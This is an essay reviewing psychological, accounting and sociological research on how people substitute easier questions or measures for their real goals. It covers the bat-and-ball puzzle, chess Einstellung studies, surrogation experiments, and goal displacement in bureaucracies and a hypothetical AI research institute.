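If people have doubts when they answer an easier question than the one asked, those doubts might give scientists who wait years for feedback an earlier warning. Kahneman called attribute substitution a silent process, but the Tom W. and Linda experiments didn't measure whether people felt uneasy about their answers. Psychologists have since tried to find out, mostly with the bat-and-ball puzzle.

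### The sum that gives ten cents

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents. But if the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10  
2x = 0.10  
x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. People who say 10 cents seem to have solved an easier equation:

x + 1.00 = 1.10

An answer of 10 cents would be correct if the bat cost $1.00, so people who give it have correctly solved a problem that leaves out the words "more than the ball". In the original problem, a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

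If the total is T and the difference is D, the ball costs (T − D)/2, while the easier equation gives T − D, which is always double the correct answer. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, used a version with 140 people in a park, where there are 100 more adults than children. The correct number of children is 20, and the tempting answer is 40. Because the error is so specific, an experimenter can usually tell from one person's answer which calculation that person did, without comparing group averages as in the Tom W. experiment.

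### A drop in confidence

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, looked for signs of doubt in people who gave the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. They gave 248 psychology undergraduates the puzzle and a control version, in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so the easy subtraction gives the correct answer. After each problem, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

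Only 21% of the students solved the bat-and-ball problem, compared with 98% for the control problem, and nearly everyone who got it wrong said 10 cents. A student who thought the puzzle said that the bat costs $1.00 should have been equally sure of both answers, because the two problems would then have been of the same kind. But the students who said 10 cents were significantly less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control problem. De Neys and his colleagues concluded that people who substitute an easier question aren't completely oblivious to the substitution.

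Machalani, Gallant and colleagues (2020), in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, repeated the study with 264 undergraduates at McGill University, changing the bat and ball to a pencil and an eraser. About half solved the problem, many more than in the original study, perhaps because some had seen it before. Confidence fell among the 44% who gave the tempting answer, as it had in the first study, but hardly changed among those who solved the problem.

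The drop therefore seems real, but its cause is less clear. Machalani and colleagues point out that a confidence rating may not measure sensitivity to substitution at all. Szollosi, Bago and colleagues (2017), in *Determinants of Confidence in the bat & ball problem*, propose that confidence depends on how hard people think the task is and whether they have tried to verify their answer, both of which predicted confidence in their study. On this account, a student might feel less sure of "10 cents" because the question looked tricky and she hadn't checked her answer, without sensing that she had answered a different question.

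This explanation could still be right even though people who solved the puzzle read the same tricky wording and stayed confident. They had probably checked their answers, or at least worked them out more carefully, which could have restored their confidence. To distinguish between the two explanations, an experimenter would need to ask people exactly what they doubted.

The doubt is usually weak, whatever it is about. The Cognitive Reflection Test is a short set of puzzles of this kind, including the bat and ball. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that people who got these puzzles wrong were as confident as people who got general-knowledge questions right. They were less confident than people who solved the puzzles, but still too confident to have much reason to check their answers.

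### Keeping the answer after a warning

If people merely failed to notice their mistake, pointing it out should fix it. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tested this in a 2023 paper that reported 59 studies with 72,310 participants. In some studies, they told people who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem that the answer was wrong and let them try again. They called those who then corrected themselves "careless", and those who still couldn't or wouldn't give the right answer "hopeless". In his review of the paper, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd notes that nearly half of online participants stuck with 10 cents after this warning.

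Stronger hints also failed to persuade many people. *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), a blog post about the paper, reproduces two versions of the problem in which the pair cost $110. One asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, and most still said $10. The other said the answer was $5 and asked people to type the number 5, and 23% still got it wrong. The post suggests that some of them suspected a trick, since psychologists do deceive participants, and thought the experimenters were testing whether they would stand by a correct answer. Some online participants may also not have read the instructions. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people sincerely believed the answer was $10.

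Another experiment is harder to explain that way. Meyer described it in *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from CUHK Business School, where he works. The researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10, and asked another group to work out the prices themselves. Most people in the second group got the wrong answer, the same $100 and $10. The researchers then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group thought so, but three-quarters of the second group tried to argue that they did.

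Both groups had the same two numbers, and the subtraction is trivial. People with no answer to defend could do it, so those defending an answer presumably could too. Meyer thinks that once people have made a mistake, it often corrupts the later reasoning that would expose it. Hurrying people greatly reduced the number who solved the puzzle, but encouraging them to take longer had little effect.

These results complicate the claim that the switch is unconscious. Byrd reports that Meyer and Frederick observe that people are often aware of how they reached 10 cents, and that one of their experiments suggests most people subtract $1.00 from $1.10. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, a paper proposing a different model of judgment, treats the error as the mindless execution of a wrong but explicit calculation rather than an intuition. It argues that intuitive estimates tend to vary, whereas nearly everyone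 who misses this puzzle gives exactly the same number.

So a person can know which sum they did and still not realize that it was the wrong one for the question. This is the more realistic possibility in research. The employer who ranks applicants by predicted sales could know exactly what the software predicts and still be sincere.

Meyer and Frederick's results also make people's reactions to correction a less reliable test of sincerity, because someone who stubbornly defends a wrong answer may still believe it. The people who insisted that $100 and $10 differ by $100 had little to gain from lying, and a researcher who has built a career on an answer might defend it just as sincerely.

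### Chess masters who thought they were still looking

Most people spend only a few moments on the bat-and-ball problem, and few have relevant expertise. The Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution that comes to mind first blocks a better one, is a closer comparison to skilled work.

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins used imaginary water jars to show that a method that has worked before can keep people from finding another. In an example from *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure out 100. Filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice, leaves 100. Luchins gave people several problems that this method solved, and then one that it didn't. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, for instance, the old method gives 42, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 gives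 25. Many participants called the final problem insoluble, while people who hadn't done the earlier problems solved it quickly.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe finding the same thing in strong chess players. They showed the players a position and asked for the shortest way for White to win. A well-known sequence called the "smothered mate", which ends with a knight attacking a king hemmed in by its own pieces, wins in five moves. A less familiar sequence wins in three. Both begin with the same queen check, but on the second move the familiar sequence brings up the knight, while the shorter one moves the queen again.

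All the players soon saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Those who found nothing shorter, and announced that the smothered mate was the shortest win, got a second position. It was identical except that one black bishop now guarded a square the knight needed, so the smothered mate no longer worked. They all found the three-move win. The researchers also gave the second position to weaker players who hadn't seen the first.

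| Skill level | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the three-move win when the familiar mate was possible | Found it when the familiar mate was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

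With the familiar mate on the board, each group of strong players did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. A player almost never loses to someone that much weaker. The groups were probably small (63% and 13% match five and one out of eight players), but the contrast between 0% and 100% for Candidate Masters is hard to explain by chance.

Expertise helped somewhat, since half the International Masters found the shorter win. *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), the original report of these experiments, tested whether people become more rigid or more flexible as they gain skill. The table gives little support to the idea that the best players are the most rigid.

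To see why players missed the shorter win, Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eyes of new groups of Candidate Masters. Again, nobody found it when the smothered mate was possible, and everybody found it when the bishop blocked that mate. The players who failed all said they had looked for a shorter win after spotting the familiar one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter win. The researchers think a familiar idea directs attention to whatever fits it, so the search keeps confirming the idea. Having seen the smothered mate slowed players down even when it was then blocked. Experts who had already seen the first position took 78 seconds to solve the second, compared with 37 seconds for equally strong players who hadn't.

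This is unusually good evidence about sincerity, because the researchers had both the players' own accounts and a record of where they looked. It's weaker evidence about substitution, because the players always understood that the question was how to win in the fewest moves. They failed to find the answer and sincerely but wrongly reported that they had looked for it. A researcher who says "we considered other approaches" could be wrong in the same way.

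### When the familiar move is a blunder

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that the effect depends heavily on how good the familiar move is. They asked 17 experts and 17 novices to choose White's best move in four positions, mixed in with others to disguise the study's purpose. Each seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but a defending piece prevented it. The familiar move was a blunder in three of the positions and still fairly good in the fourth, though a better move existed elsewhere on the board.

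Eight of the experts and eight of the novices chose the familiar move when it was fairly good, but none of the experts and only a minority of the novices chose it when it was a blunder. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players have more reason to look elsewhere when they can see that the familiar idea has failed than when it yields a decent move. Only one position had a fairly good familiar move, so something else about that position could have mattered. But Meyer came to a similar conclusion about the bat and ball. He said the only way to stop people giving the wrong answer was to change the question so that the easy sum no longer led to a plausible answer. If this holds for research, the easier problems that last longest should be the ones that yield respectable results.

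Sheridan and Reingold also interviewed the players afterwards. Of the 16 who chose the fairly good move, two experts and four novices hadn't ruled out that it led to checkmate, which it didn't. The rest thought it improved White's position, though several experts played it without being sure it was best.

Their eye-tracking results are a reason for some caution about the earlier study. Experts who found the best move also kept glancing back at the corner, apparently to plan how that move would affect the pieces there, so total looking time can make players seem more fixated than they are. The Candidate Masters who missed the three-move win can't have been planning around a move they never found, but some may have been looking for a faster win within the smothered mate, which would be a sensible place to look.

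### Different ways of not noticing

The participants in these studies were students, online volunteers and chess players, not researchers choosing problems. Each had the question in front of them and a few minutes to answer it, and the experimenters knew the right answer. Bilalić and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that the same mechanism leads scientists to ignore evidence against their theories.

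The experiments show that "unnoticed" can describe people in different states of mind. Some may have no sense that anything is wrong. Others feel a faint doubt and answer anyway, as many of De Neys's students seem to have done. The chess players believed they were searching widely when they were mostly looking at the same few squares. "Unnoticed" hardly fits people who kept answering 10 cents after a warning, though many of them may have been sincere.

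These states would leave different traces in a real research project. A researcher with a faint doubt might mention it in a notebook or a message to a colleague. One who resembled the chess players would sincerely describe a search for alternatives in private notes, so an investigator would also have to check which alternatives the researcher had spent time on.

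## Experiments in which a measure replaces the goal

Most research projects rely on at least one measure, whereas solving the bat-and-ball puzzle or finding a checkmate requires none. This could help explain why some substitutions last for years, since researchers can keep collecting numbers long after they stop thinking about what the measure stands for. Accounting researchers have studied the problem in experiments about managers, whose employers turn a vague strategy into figures and judge the managers by those figures.

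In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term surrogation for treating a measure of a goal as if it were the goal. If a company wants satisfied customers and tracks their satisfaction with a survey, a manager who surrogates treats the score as satisfaction itself. The manager may reject an improvement that customers would welcome, because the survey has no question about it. Sociologists call a similar pattern in whole organizations goal displacement.

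### Why the measure comes to mind first

Choi and colleagues based their account on Kahneman and Frederick's theory of attribute substitution. In the survey example, satisfaction is abstract and scattered across thousands of people, so the manager judges it by the score, a single number that she sees regularly. The Linda problem worked in much the same way, except that nobody had told the participants to judge probability by similarity. The manager's employer chose the survey to represent satisfaction, so she has a good reason to consult it, which may make it harder to notice that the score has replaced satisfaction.

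If this account is right, paying people according to a measure should make surrogation worse, because the pay draws attention to the measure. Basing pay on several measures of the same strategy should worsen it less, presumably because people can't then mistake any single measure for the whole strategy. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that people surrogated more when their pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

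### Confusion or greed

Suppose a manager whose bonus depends on the survey score chooses a project that would do more for the score over one that would do more for customers. She may have confused the score with customer satisfaction, or she may just want the bonus, so her choice is weak evidence of what she believes.

The 2012 research changed the incentives to distinguish between the two explanations. Someone who only wanted the money would have no reason to favor the measure without a bonus, and would have a reason to avoid it if favoring it cost them money. Surrogation persisted in both cases, so greed can't be the whole explanation.

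The participants may still have been drawing a sensible conclusion. An employee who learns that her company pays for survey scores may infer that the company cares about them, and she may go on thinking so after the bonus ends. He, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making*, cite the 2012 experiments among research on how signals from performance measures affect the way people do a task. Similarly, a graduate student who sees every paper in a field report the same score may reasonably conclude that the field exists to improve it.

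Other experiments on pay don't separate confusion from greed. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online participants to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They read that the cheaper water might be worse in ways the figures didn't capture, then chose among nine chemical treatments, all within the acceptable range for water quality. Half received a fixed sum and half 20% of whatever the plant saved. Akinyele also varied whether the city council wanted to maximize savings regardless of a consultant's warning or was willing to consider the warning.

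| | Council ignores the warning | Council considers the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 4.85 | 4.26 |
| Share of the savings | 7.20 | 6.76 |

The figures are average choices on the nine-option scale, where Akinyele counted a higher number as more surrogation. Pay changed the average by about one standard deviation, a large effect. But participants paid a share of the savings earned more by saving more, so they could have understood the risk to the water and chosen the money. Akinyele allows that managers may surrogate "consciously", which stretches the term to include people who haven't confused the measure with the goal.

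The council's attitude made no significant difference (p = 0.345), although participants had clearly noticed it. With only 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The same ambiguity affects a popular real-world example. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* attributes the Wells Fargo scandal to surrogation. The bank measured success by the number of accounts per customer, which led to 3.5 million unauthorized accounts. The employees who opened them can hardly have thought they were building good relationships with customers. The executives who watched the number rise may have thought so, but the number of accounts can't show whether they did.

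### Gaming that turns into belief

Greed and confusion may not be competing explanations, because one can lead to the other. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes technicians who are supposed to fix problems quickly and reliably, but whose employer counts the tickets they close per shift. If they concentrate on closing tickets, accountants call it operational distortion. It isn't yet surrogation, because the technicians may still know that closing tickets isn't the goal.

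In a 2019 study by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley, participants whose pay depended on a single measure distorted their decisions to raise it. The distortion partly explained why they came to believe that the measure had more to do with the real outcome. Bentley proposes that this change in belief comes from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. Someone who has spent a week closing tickets can relieve that discomfort by deciding that closed tickets are a good sign of solved problems. Letting people explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the change in belief. It helped most among people with a strong preference for consistency, which fits Bentley's explanation.

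This makes it harder to tell when a researcher became sincere. She might choose a convenient measure while knowing its faults, defend it in a grant application, and believe in it by the time the results come out. An investigator who interviewed her then would find her sincere, even though her notes from the first month would show that she knew the measure's faults. Bentley's participants made this change within an experiment, so researchers might well make it over several years, though his study can't show that they do.

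### Measures without a bonus

Paul Black, Thomas Meservy, William Tayler and Jeffrey Williams reported in 2021 that a measure can replace a goal even without a bonus for raising it. Participants treated a measure as if it were the goal merely because they had received it, even when they knew that it counted no more than other measures toward their pay. The finding is relevant to researchers because most of them don't receive a bonus each time a score goes up.

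In a 1987 experiment unrelated to pay, Fischer and colleagues asked people to weigh the cost of controlling pollution against its effects. They presented the effects as illness, the outcome that mattered, in one set of judgments and as emissions, a proxy for illness, in the other. Participants knew how emissions and illness were related.

Their judgments about illness imply what their judgments about emissions should have been. If u(c, h) is the value someone places on a cost c together with h cases of illness, and p(h | e) is the probability of h cases when emissions are e, then the value of that cost together with those emissions should be

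U(c, e) = Σₕ p(h | e) u(c, h)

Suppose someone would pay $10,000 to prevent each case of illness, and a certain cut in emissions prevents 20 cases on average. The cut should then be worth $200,000 to them. If they would pay $300,000, they are giving too much weight to emissions, the proxy for illness.

Nearly all the participants gave emissions far too much weight. In a simulated policy decision, this error would have led to substantially worse choices by the participants' own standards. The test is stronger than most because it compared each person's judgments about the proxy with their own judgments about the real goal. Participants also had nothing to gain from the error. Some may have disliked emissions for reasons other than illness, such as damage to rivers, so part of the extra weight may not have been a mistake. The experiment also shows something milder than full surrogation, since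 a person can give a proxy too much weight and still know that it's a proxy.

He and colleagues found that how people expect to be judged can have a similar effect. Participants assessed a company's subsidiary and wrote a justification. Some knew that evaluators would judge how they approached the task, while others knew that evaluators would judge how well their conclusions served the company's objectives.

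In the first experiment, everyone received the same financial history, but some saw it in smaller units, and so in larger numbers, such as $5,000 thousand instead of $5 million. The larger numbers led people who were judged on their procedure to estimate higher profits and recommend more investment, but made no significant difference to people who were judged on the company's objectives.

The second experiment kept the subsidiary's net income the same but varied whether it came from lasting sources or one-off gains. Lasting sources indicate better future prospects. People who were judged on the company's objectives correctly rated the subsidiary more highly when its income came from lasting sources, while people who were judged on their procedure distinguished less between the two. The second group seems to have substituted net income for future prospects, although nobody had offered them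 a bonus for raising it.

Bentley's participants substituted the measure for the goal less when they could explain themselves, whereas some participants here had to explain themselves and still fixated on the obvious number. What people have to justify may therefore matter more than whether they justify anything. Peer reviewers often ask authors to defend each step of an analysis. If these results carry over to research, defending the steps won't do much to make authors ask whether the analysis answers their original question.

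### What makes surrogation less likely

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogate less when they help choose the strategy. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that taking part in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" looks too strong, because paying people on several measures had reduced surrogation in the researchers' earlier experiments.

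In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Kelly Wang, Mandy Cheng and Linda Chang report that giving managers freedom to change the measures reduced surrogation in decisions about product innovation when the business environment was changing quickly and the investments had opportunity costs. They told UNSW BusinessThink that this freedom works because it leads managers to ask whether a measure is still appropriate, which reminds them that the measure and the strategy are different.

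*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Black, Kirwan and colleagues, 2024) reports brain scans of people reading phrases that described either strategies or measures. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to measures than to strategies. This fits the idea that a measure is easier to bring to mind, though a scan can't show whether someone has mistaken the measure for the goal.

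Black and colleagues also found that greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. They interpret this as evidence that mental effort can reduce surrogation. But people who already see the difference between a measure and a strategy may take longer because they have more to consider. Encouraging people to spend longer on the bat-and-ball problem had little effect, so telling researchers to think harder may do little too.

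Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Tayler is an author of the 2012 and 2013 papers, the 2021 study of measures without pay and the brain-imaging study. Outside that circle, a much older experiment by Fischer and recent ones by He support the same conclusion, but they tested related errors and didn't repeat the original experiments.

### When researchers build their own measures

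The participants in the management experiments received both a goal and a measure, whereas a scientist usually has to build or choose a measure while still working out what the goal is.

That might protect scientists. Someone who has built a measure knows what she left out of it and can change it when it stops working, as Wang's managers could. She has usually chosen the goal as well, which helped in the 2013 study. But those participants chose a strategy, not a measure, and choosing a measure might not have helped them in the same way.

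It could also make scientists more vulnerable to confusing the measure with the goal. A researcher who spends two years building a measure has a strong motive to believe in it, and by Bentley's account, working with it could itself produce that belief. She may also change the goal to fit the measure. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) quotes an earlier warning that once scientists have a scale for some quality, they usually change their concept of the quality to match the scale. A manager who confuses survey scores with satisfaction can reread the company's strategy to find the original goal, but a researcher who has changed her goal to match her measure will find no difference when she compares them.

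Some employers encourage surrogation. Jeff Reinking and colleagues studied 27 executives and mid-level managers and found that executives deliberately designed dashboards of performance figures so that the managers below them would treat the figures as the strategy. The managers thought the dashboards improved performance. Managers in such a company may sincerely take a measure for the goal, even though the executives who chose it know that it is a proxy.

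Research can also become divided, without anyone intending it, between the person who devises a measure and the people who use it. This happens when researchers adopt a test because everyone else reports scores on it. The experiments probably apply better to these researchers than to the test's inventor, because they, like the participants, were given a measure someone else had chosen. Unlike the participants, they may never be told the goal separately.

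## Field studies of organizations that lost sight of their aims

Participants in the surrogation experiments confused the goal with a measure only minutes after learning it. People in a real organization may follow rules and report figures for decades after anyone last explained the purpose of either. Goal displacement occurs when an organization's procedures, measures or survival replace its original aims.

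### Merton's conscientious official

The best-known explanation of how organizations lose sight of their aims comes from a 1940 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large bureaucracy needs its officials to act reliably, and therefore to follow rules. Merton thought officials would do so only if they also felt strongly about their duty, and that bureaucracies encourage this feeling with steady promotion and pensions. Bureaucracies tend to instill more of it than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load.

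Officials who once followed a rule because it served the organization's aims then come to value following it for its own sake. This does little harm in the ordinary cases the rule was written for. But officials also apply it to cases that nobody foresaw, where it may defeat its own purpose. Devotion to rules therefore causes failures in particular cases, even though it makes a bureaucracy efficient in general.

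Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American expedition, in a ship flying the American flag, to territory that Americans claimed.

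Merton's official is conscientious and would sincerely believe they were doing the job well. Merton thought it too easy to blame resistance to change on vested interests, and gave more weight to pride in one's craft. He also wrote that members of an organization seldom fully realize that a rule is failing while it still has meaning for them.

But Merton offers this as theory, and he ends his essay by calling for empirical studies. The Balchen story comes from a newspaper report, in which bureau officials said that treating the expedition's base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question, which they had no authority to do. They may have understood the purpose of the residence rule but felt unable to bend it.

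The theory fits research best where a rule began as a safeguard. Statisticians recommended significance tests partly to stop researchers from reading too much into chance results. A scientist who now treats a significant result as the aim of an experiment may be as dutiful as Merton's official.

### Survival and allies

Organizations can lose sight of their aims without strict rules. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels, a former member of the German Social Democratic Party, published a study of Europe's socialist parties. He argued that a party that wants to fight for workers needs paid officials, newspapers and funds. The officials become hard to replace because they acquire skills that ordinary members lack, and they depend on the party for a living. They start to think it reckless to do anything that might provoke the government into suppressing the party. As the party grows, it has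 more to lose, and its leaders come to care more about preserving it than about the revolution it was supposed to bring.

Michels thought officials identified with the party so completely that they confused its interests with their own. A leader who called off a strike could therefore sincerely believe he was protecting the cause. He might also have been right, since a banned party can do little for workers. Merton's explanation should apply least to a young organization with few rules, but Michels's applies to any organization with a payroll and something to lose, and a small research nonprofit may have both within a year.

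Philip Selznick described a different process in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the agency in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. To win local support, the agency ran much of its farm program through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organization of better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's decisions to head off a threat from them.

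The new allies brought their own aims, and the farm program came to favor better-off farmers. The agency sided against other federal bodies that were trying to help poor farmers. It also retreated from a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. Officials called the arrangement "grass-roots" democracy, a phrase Selznick thought vague enough to obscure what the agency had given up.

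The harm is clearer here than in the Balchen case, because the change affected which farmers got help. The officials' sincerity is harder to judge. Some probably believed in the grass-roots ideal, but others may have recognized a compromise and thought it worth making so that the agency would survive. The same doubt would arise about a research institute that changed its agenda after taking money or advisers from AI companies.

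### An employment agency and its statistics

*Formal Organization* (Blau, 1957) draws on Peter Blau's fieldwork in two American government agencies, where he observed the effects of measures directly. One agency was a public employment office, whose interviewers were supposed to match job seekers with job openings.

An employment office at first judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* reports that the interviewers rushed through them and placed very few applicants in jobs. V. F. Ridgway included the case in a 1956 review of performance measures.

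The office then began to keep fuller statistics on each interviewer, including how many clients the interviewer referred to employers, how many of those clients the employers hired, and what share of interviews led to a referral. Interviewers could compare their figures with their colleagues', and they turned their attention to placements.

Blau reports that productivity rose. Interviewers also got on better with their supervisors, who no longer had to check on them constantly and could present criticism as help in improving their record. Clients were treated more impartially, because interviewers now ignored anything about them that didn't affect placement. Some clients resented this detachment, and interviewers relieved the tension by complaining and joking about clients with colleagues.

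The statistics also made interviewers compete for job openings, and some hid new openings from their colleagues. If one interviewer hid an opening for a dressmaker, a dressmaker who saw a different interviewer could go home without a job. Blau found that competitive interviewers made more placements than their colleagues, but that more competitive groups made fewer placements than less competitive ones.

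Interviewers changed their work to suit whatever the office counted. Counting interviews left people without jobs, while counting placements brought the work closer to the office's purpose. But we don't know whether the interviewers ever believed that holding interviews was the point. They changed how they worked when the statistics changed, which suggests that many knew they had been working to improve their statistics. Others may have sincerely believed in the first measure and then in the second.

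Ridgway's review describes a case where sincerity is even less likely. A law enforcement agency expected its investigators to complete eight cases a month. Toward the end of each month, they picked quick, easy cases to meet the quota, while more urgent and difficult ones waited. Because they chose these cases for being easy, they knew they were leaving harder ones.

Blau's fieldwork also led him to disagree with Merton. In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), he concluded that officials cling to rules more because they feel insecure among their colleagues and superiors than because they identify with the rules. Officials who felt secure often welcomed change. If he was right, some people who look like Merton's devoted officials are anxious instead, and may know that a rule isn't working.

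Ridgway doubted that adding more measures would solve the problem. Someone judged on several figures has to decide whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another, and can't work that out from the figures alone. Combining them into a single score fixes the weights, but he described a composite score in the US Air Force that lowered morale and set crews against one another. His account is less encouraging than the experiments by Choi and colleagues, in which paying people based on several measures reduced surrogation. The two findings are compatible, since a person can remember that no single figure is the goal and still not know how to balance the figures.

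According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway's most quoted point is that people tend to think a measure defines what matters in their job, even if it was introduced only for information. A research director who starts counting papers out of curiosity may therefore change what the staff work on.

### Goals that nobody can count

The employment office could discover that its first measure was failing, because it could check whether people had jobs. Many organizations have goals that are much harder to observe. Warner and Havens (1968) argue in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* that these intangible goals are the easiest to displace.

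Suppose an institute is founded to ensure that AI systems more capable than people will act as people intend. Nobody can yet measure how close it is to that goal, but its director still has to hire and promote researchers and persuade a funder to renew the grant. She can count papers, citations and scores on standard tests, so she reports those each year. In the first year, everyone knows that the papers are a means to an end. After five years, the funder asks for papers, the senior staff hold their positions because of their papers, and the newest recruits have never heard colleagues discuss success in any other way. All this can happen without anyone lying, and the papers may be good.

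The founders' goal no longer affects what anyone at the institute does, because no result could show that the institute had failed to advance it. The goal is probably still on the website, and researchers may sincerely cite it in the introduction to every paper.

This vagueness makes displacement easier, but also harder to prove. Blau could compare interviews with placements, but a critic of the institute would have to say what five years of real progress would have looked like, and its researchers could reasonably disagree. If Warner and Havens are right, displacement should be most common in the organizations where it is hardest for outsiders to detect.

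Later studies have mostly examined goals that someone can count. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied a US job-training program in which a federal agency set performance measures for local agencies. Local managers learned to game the measures. The federal agency noticed and revised them, but the revised measures could lead to new gaming. This supports Blau's observation that behavior follows the measures, although these managers were gaming them deliberately.

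In the 1990s the Australian government began to distribute some university funding according to the number of publications. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that Australian researchers then published more, but that the impact of their work fell relative to other countries'. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues reanalyzed the case in 2017 using data from a longer period and concluded that both output and quality had improved. Even if Butler was right, her figures don't establish whether researchers came to think of publishing as the purpose of research or just responded to the money. Both studies also used citations as a proxy for quality.

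### Displacement or learning

The main objection is that organizations can legitimately change their goals. A goal that made sense at the founding may prove impossible or badly conceived, or may already have been achieved, and an organization that kept to it anyway would also deserve criticism. Blau describes change in organizations as partly a learning process, in which solving one problem creates another and people gain experience.

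The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. Once a vaccine had largely defeated the disease, the charity turned to birth defects. Its leaders surely wanted the organization to survive, as Michels would have predicted. But they announced the change, so donors could decide whether to keep giving, and nobody claimed that research on birth defects was progress against polio.

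An institute can be as open about narrowing its research as the Singapore Consensus was about narrowing alignment to behavior. If the institute's researchers learned something from trying the broader problem, they should be able to say what they tried, why it failed and what the narrower results leave unanswered. Records from the time should show that the reasons came before the change. In a case of displacement, the new work more likely started when a grant or a convenient measure became available, and the reasons came later, if at all. The institute would also keep describing its results as progress on the original question.

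None of this is conclusive, because people who changed course because they learned something often keep poor records, and people who drifted can write persuasive explanations. It would help to know what evidence would make the researchers return to the original question. Those whochose the new question deliberately can usually name some, but those who drifted may not realize they have left the original one.

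### What an observer can see

Fieldwork is well suited to showing how a switch happens. Blau saw interviewers change their work as the statistics changed, which a year-end survey would not have captured. A fieldworker can also see harm that doesn't show up in an organization's own figures, such as openings that never reached the right client.

Field studies are much less useful for estimating how common goal displacement is. Blau pointed out that a study of an organization as a whole covers a single case, no matter how many people the researcher observes. He suggested comparing departments within one organization, as he did with the more and less competitive groups of interviewers. Sociologists also have little reason to spend a year in an agency that is doing what it was founded to do, so the famous cases probably make goal displacement look more common than it is.

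Beliefs are the hardest thing for a fieldworker to observe, because he sees only what people do and hears only what they say to a visitor. The interviewers' jokes about their clients, for example, don't reveal what the interviewers thought an employment office was for. Blau recommended studying change in organizations by adapting the panel method, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly. At a research institute, someone could ask each new recruit what problem the institute exists to solve and what would count as failure, then ask again every year without showing them their earlier answers. If the answers slowly came to match whatever the institute was measuring, and the recruits insisted that they had always thought so, that would be better evidence of sincere displacement than any of the classic studies provides.

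## Studies of how vague goals become measurable tasks

Passi and Barocas saw a goal change within months at a company they call CarCorp, while one of them worked as a data scientist for its parent company.

### From good leads to a credit score

CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells those details to dealers as "leads". In 2017 its project manager wanted to use machine learning to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

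Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on "financeability", meaning whether the dealer could arrange a loan for the person. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve one.

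For that, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had handled close to two million leads that year, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain. The data scientists asked CarCorp to start collecting this information, and meanwhile everyone looked for a substitute.

The team chose credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. US law kept CarCorp from getting anyone's exact score without consent, so it relied on approximate ranges from other companies, which it had for only about 10% of its leads. The team hoped to predict the rest, but the ranges overlapped, since one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. Market research and some word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the business analysts suggested a shortcut. The team now only had to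 predict whether each person's score was above or below 500.

Many people were in the 476–525 range, which includes both sides of the cutoff. The best models for separating them did slightly better than chance. Free tax data didn't help, and the team couldn't tell whether commercial credit data would help without buying it first. The project stopped about two months later.

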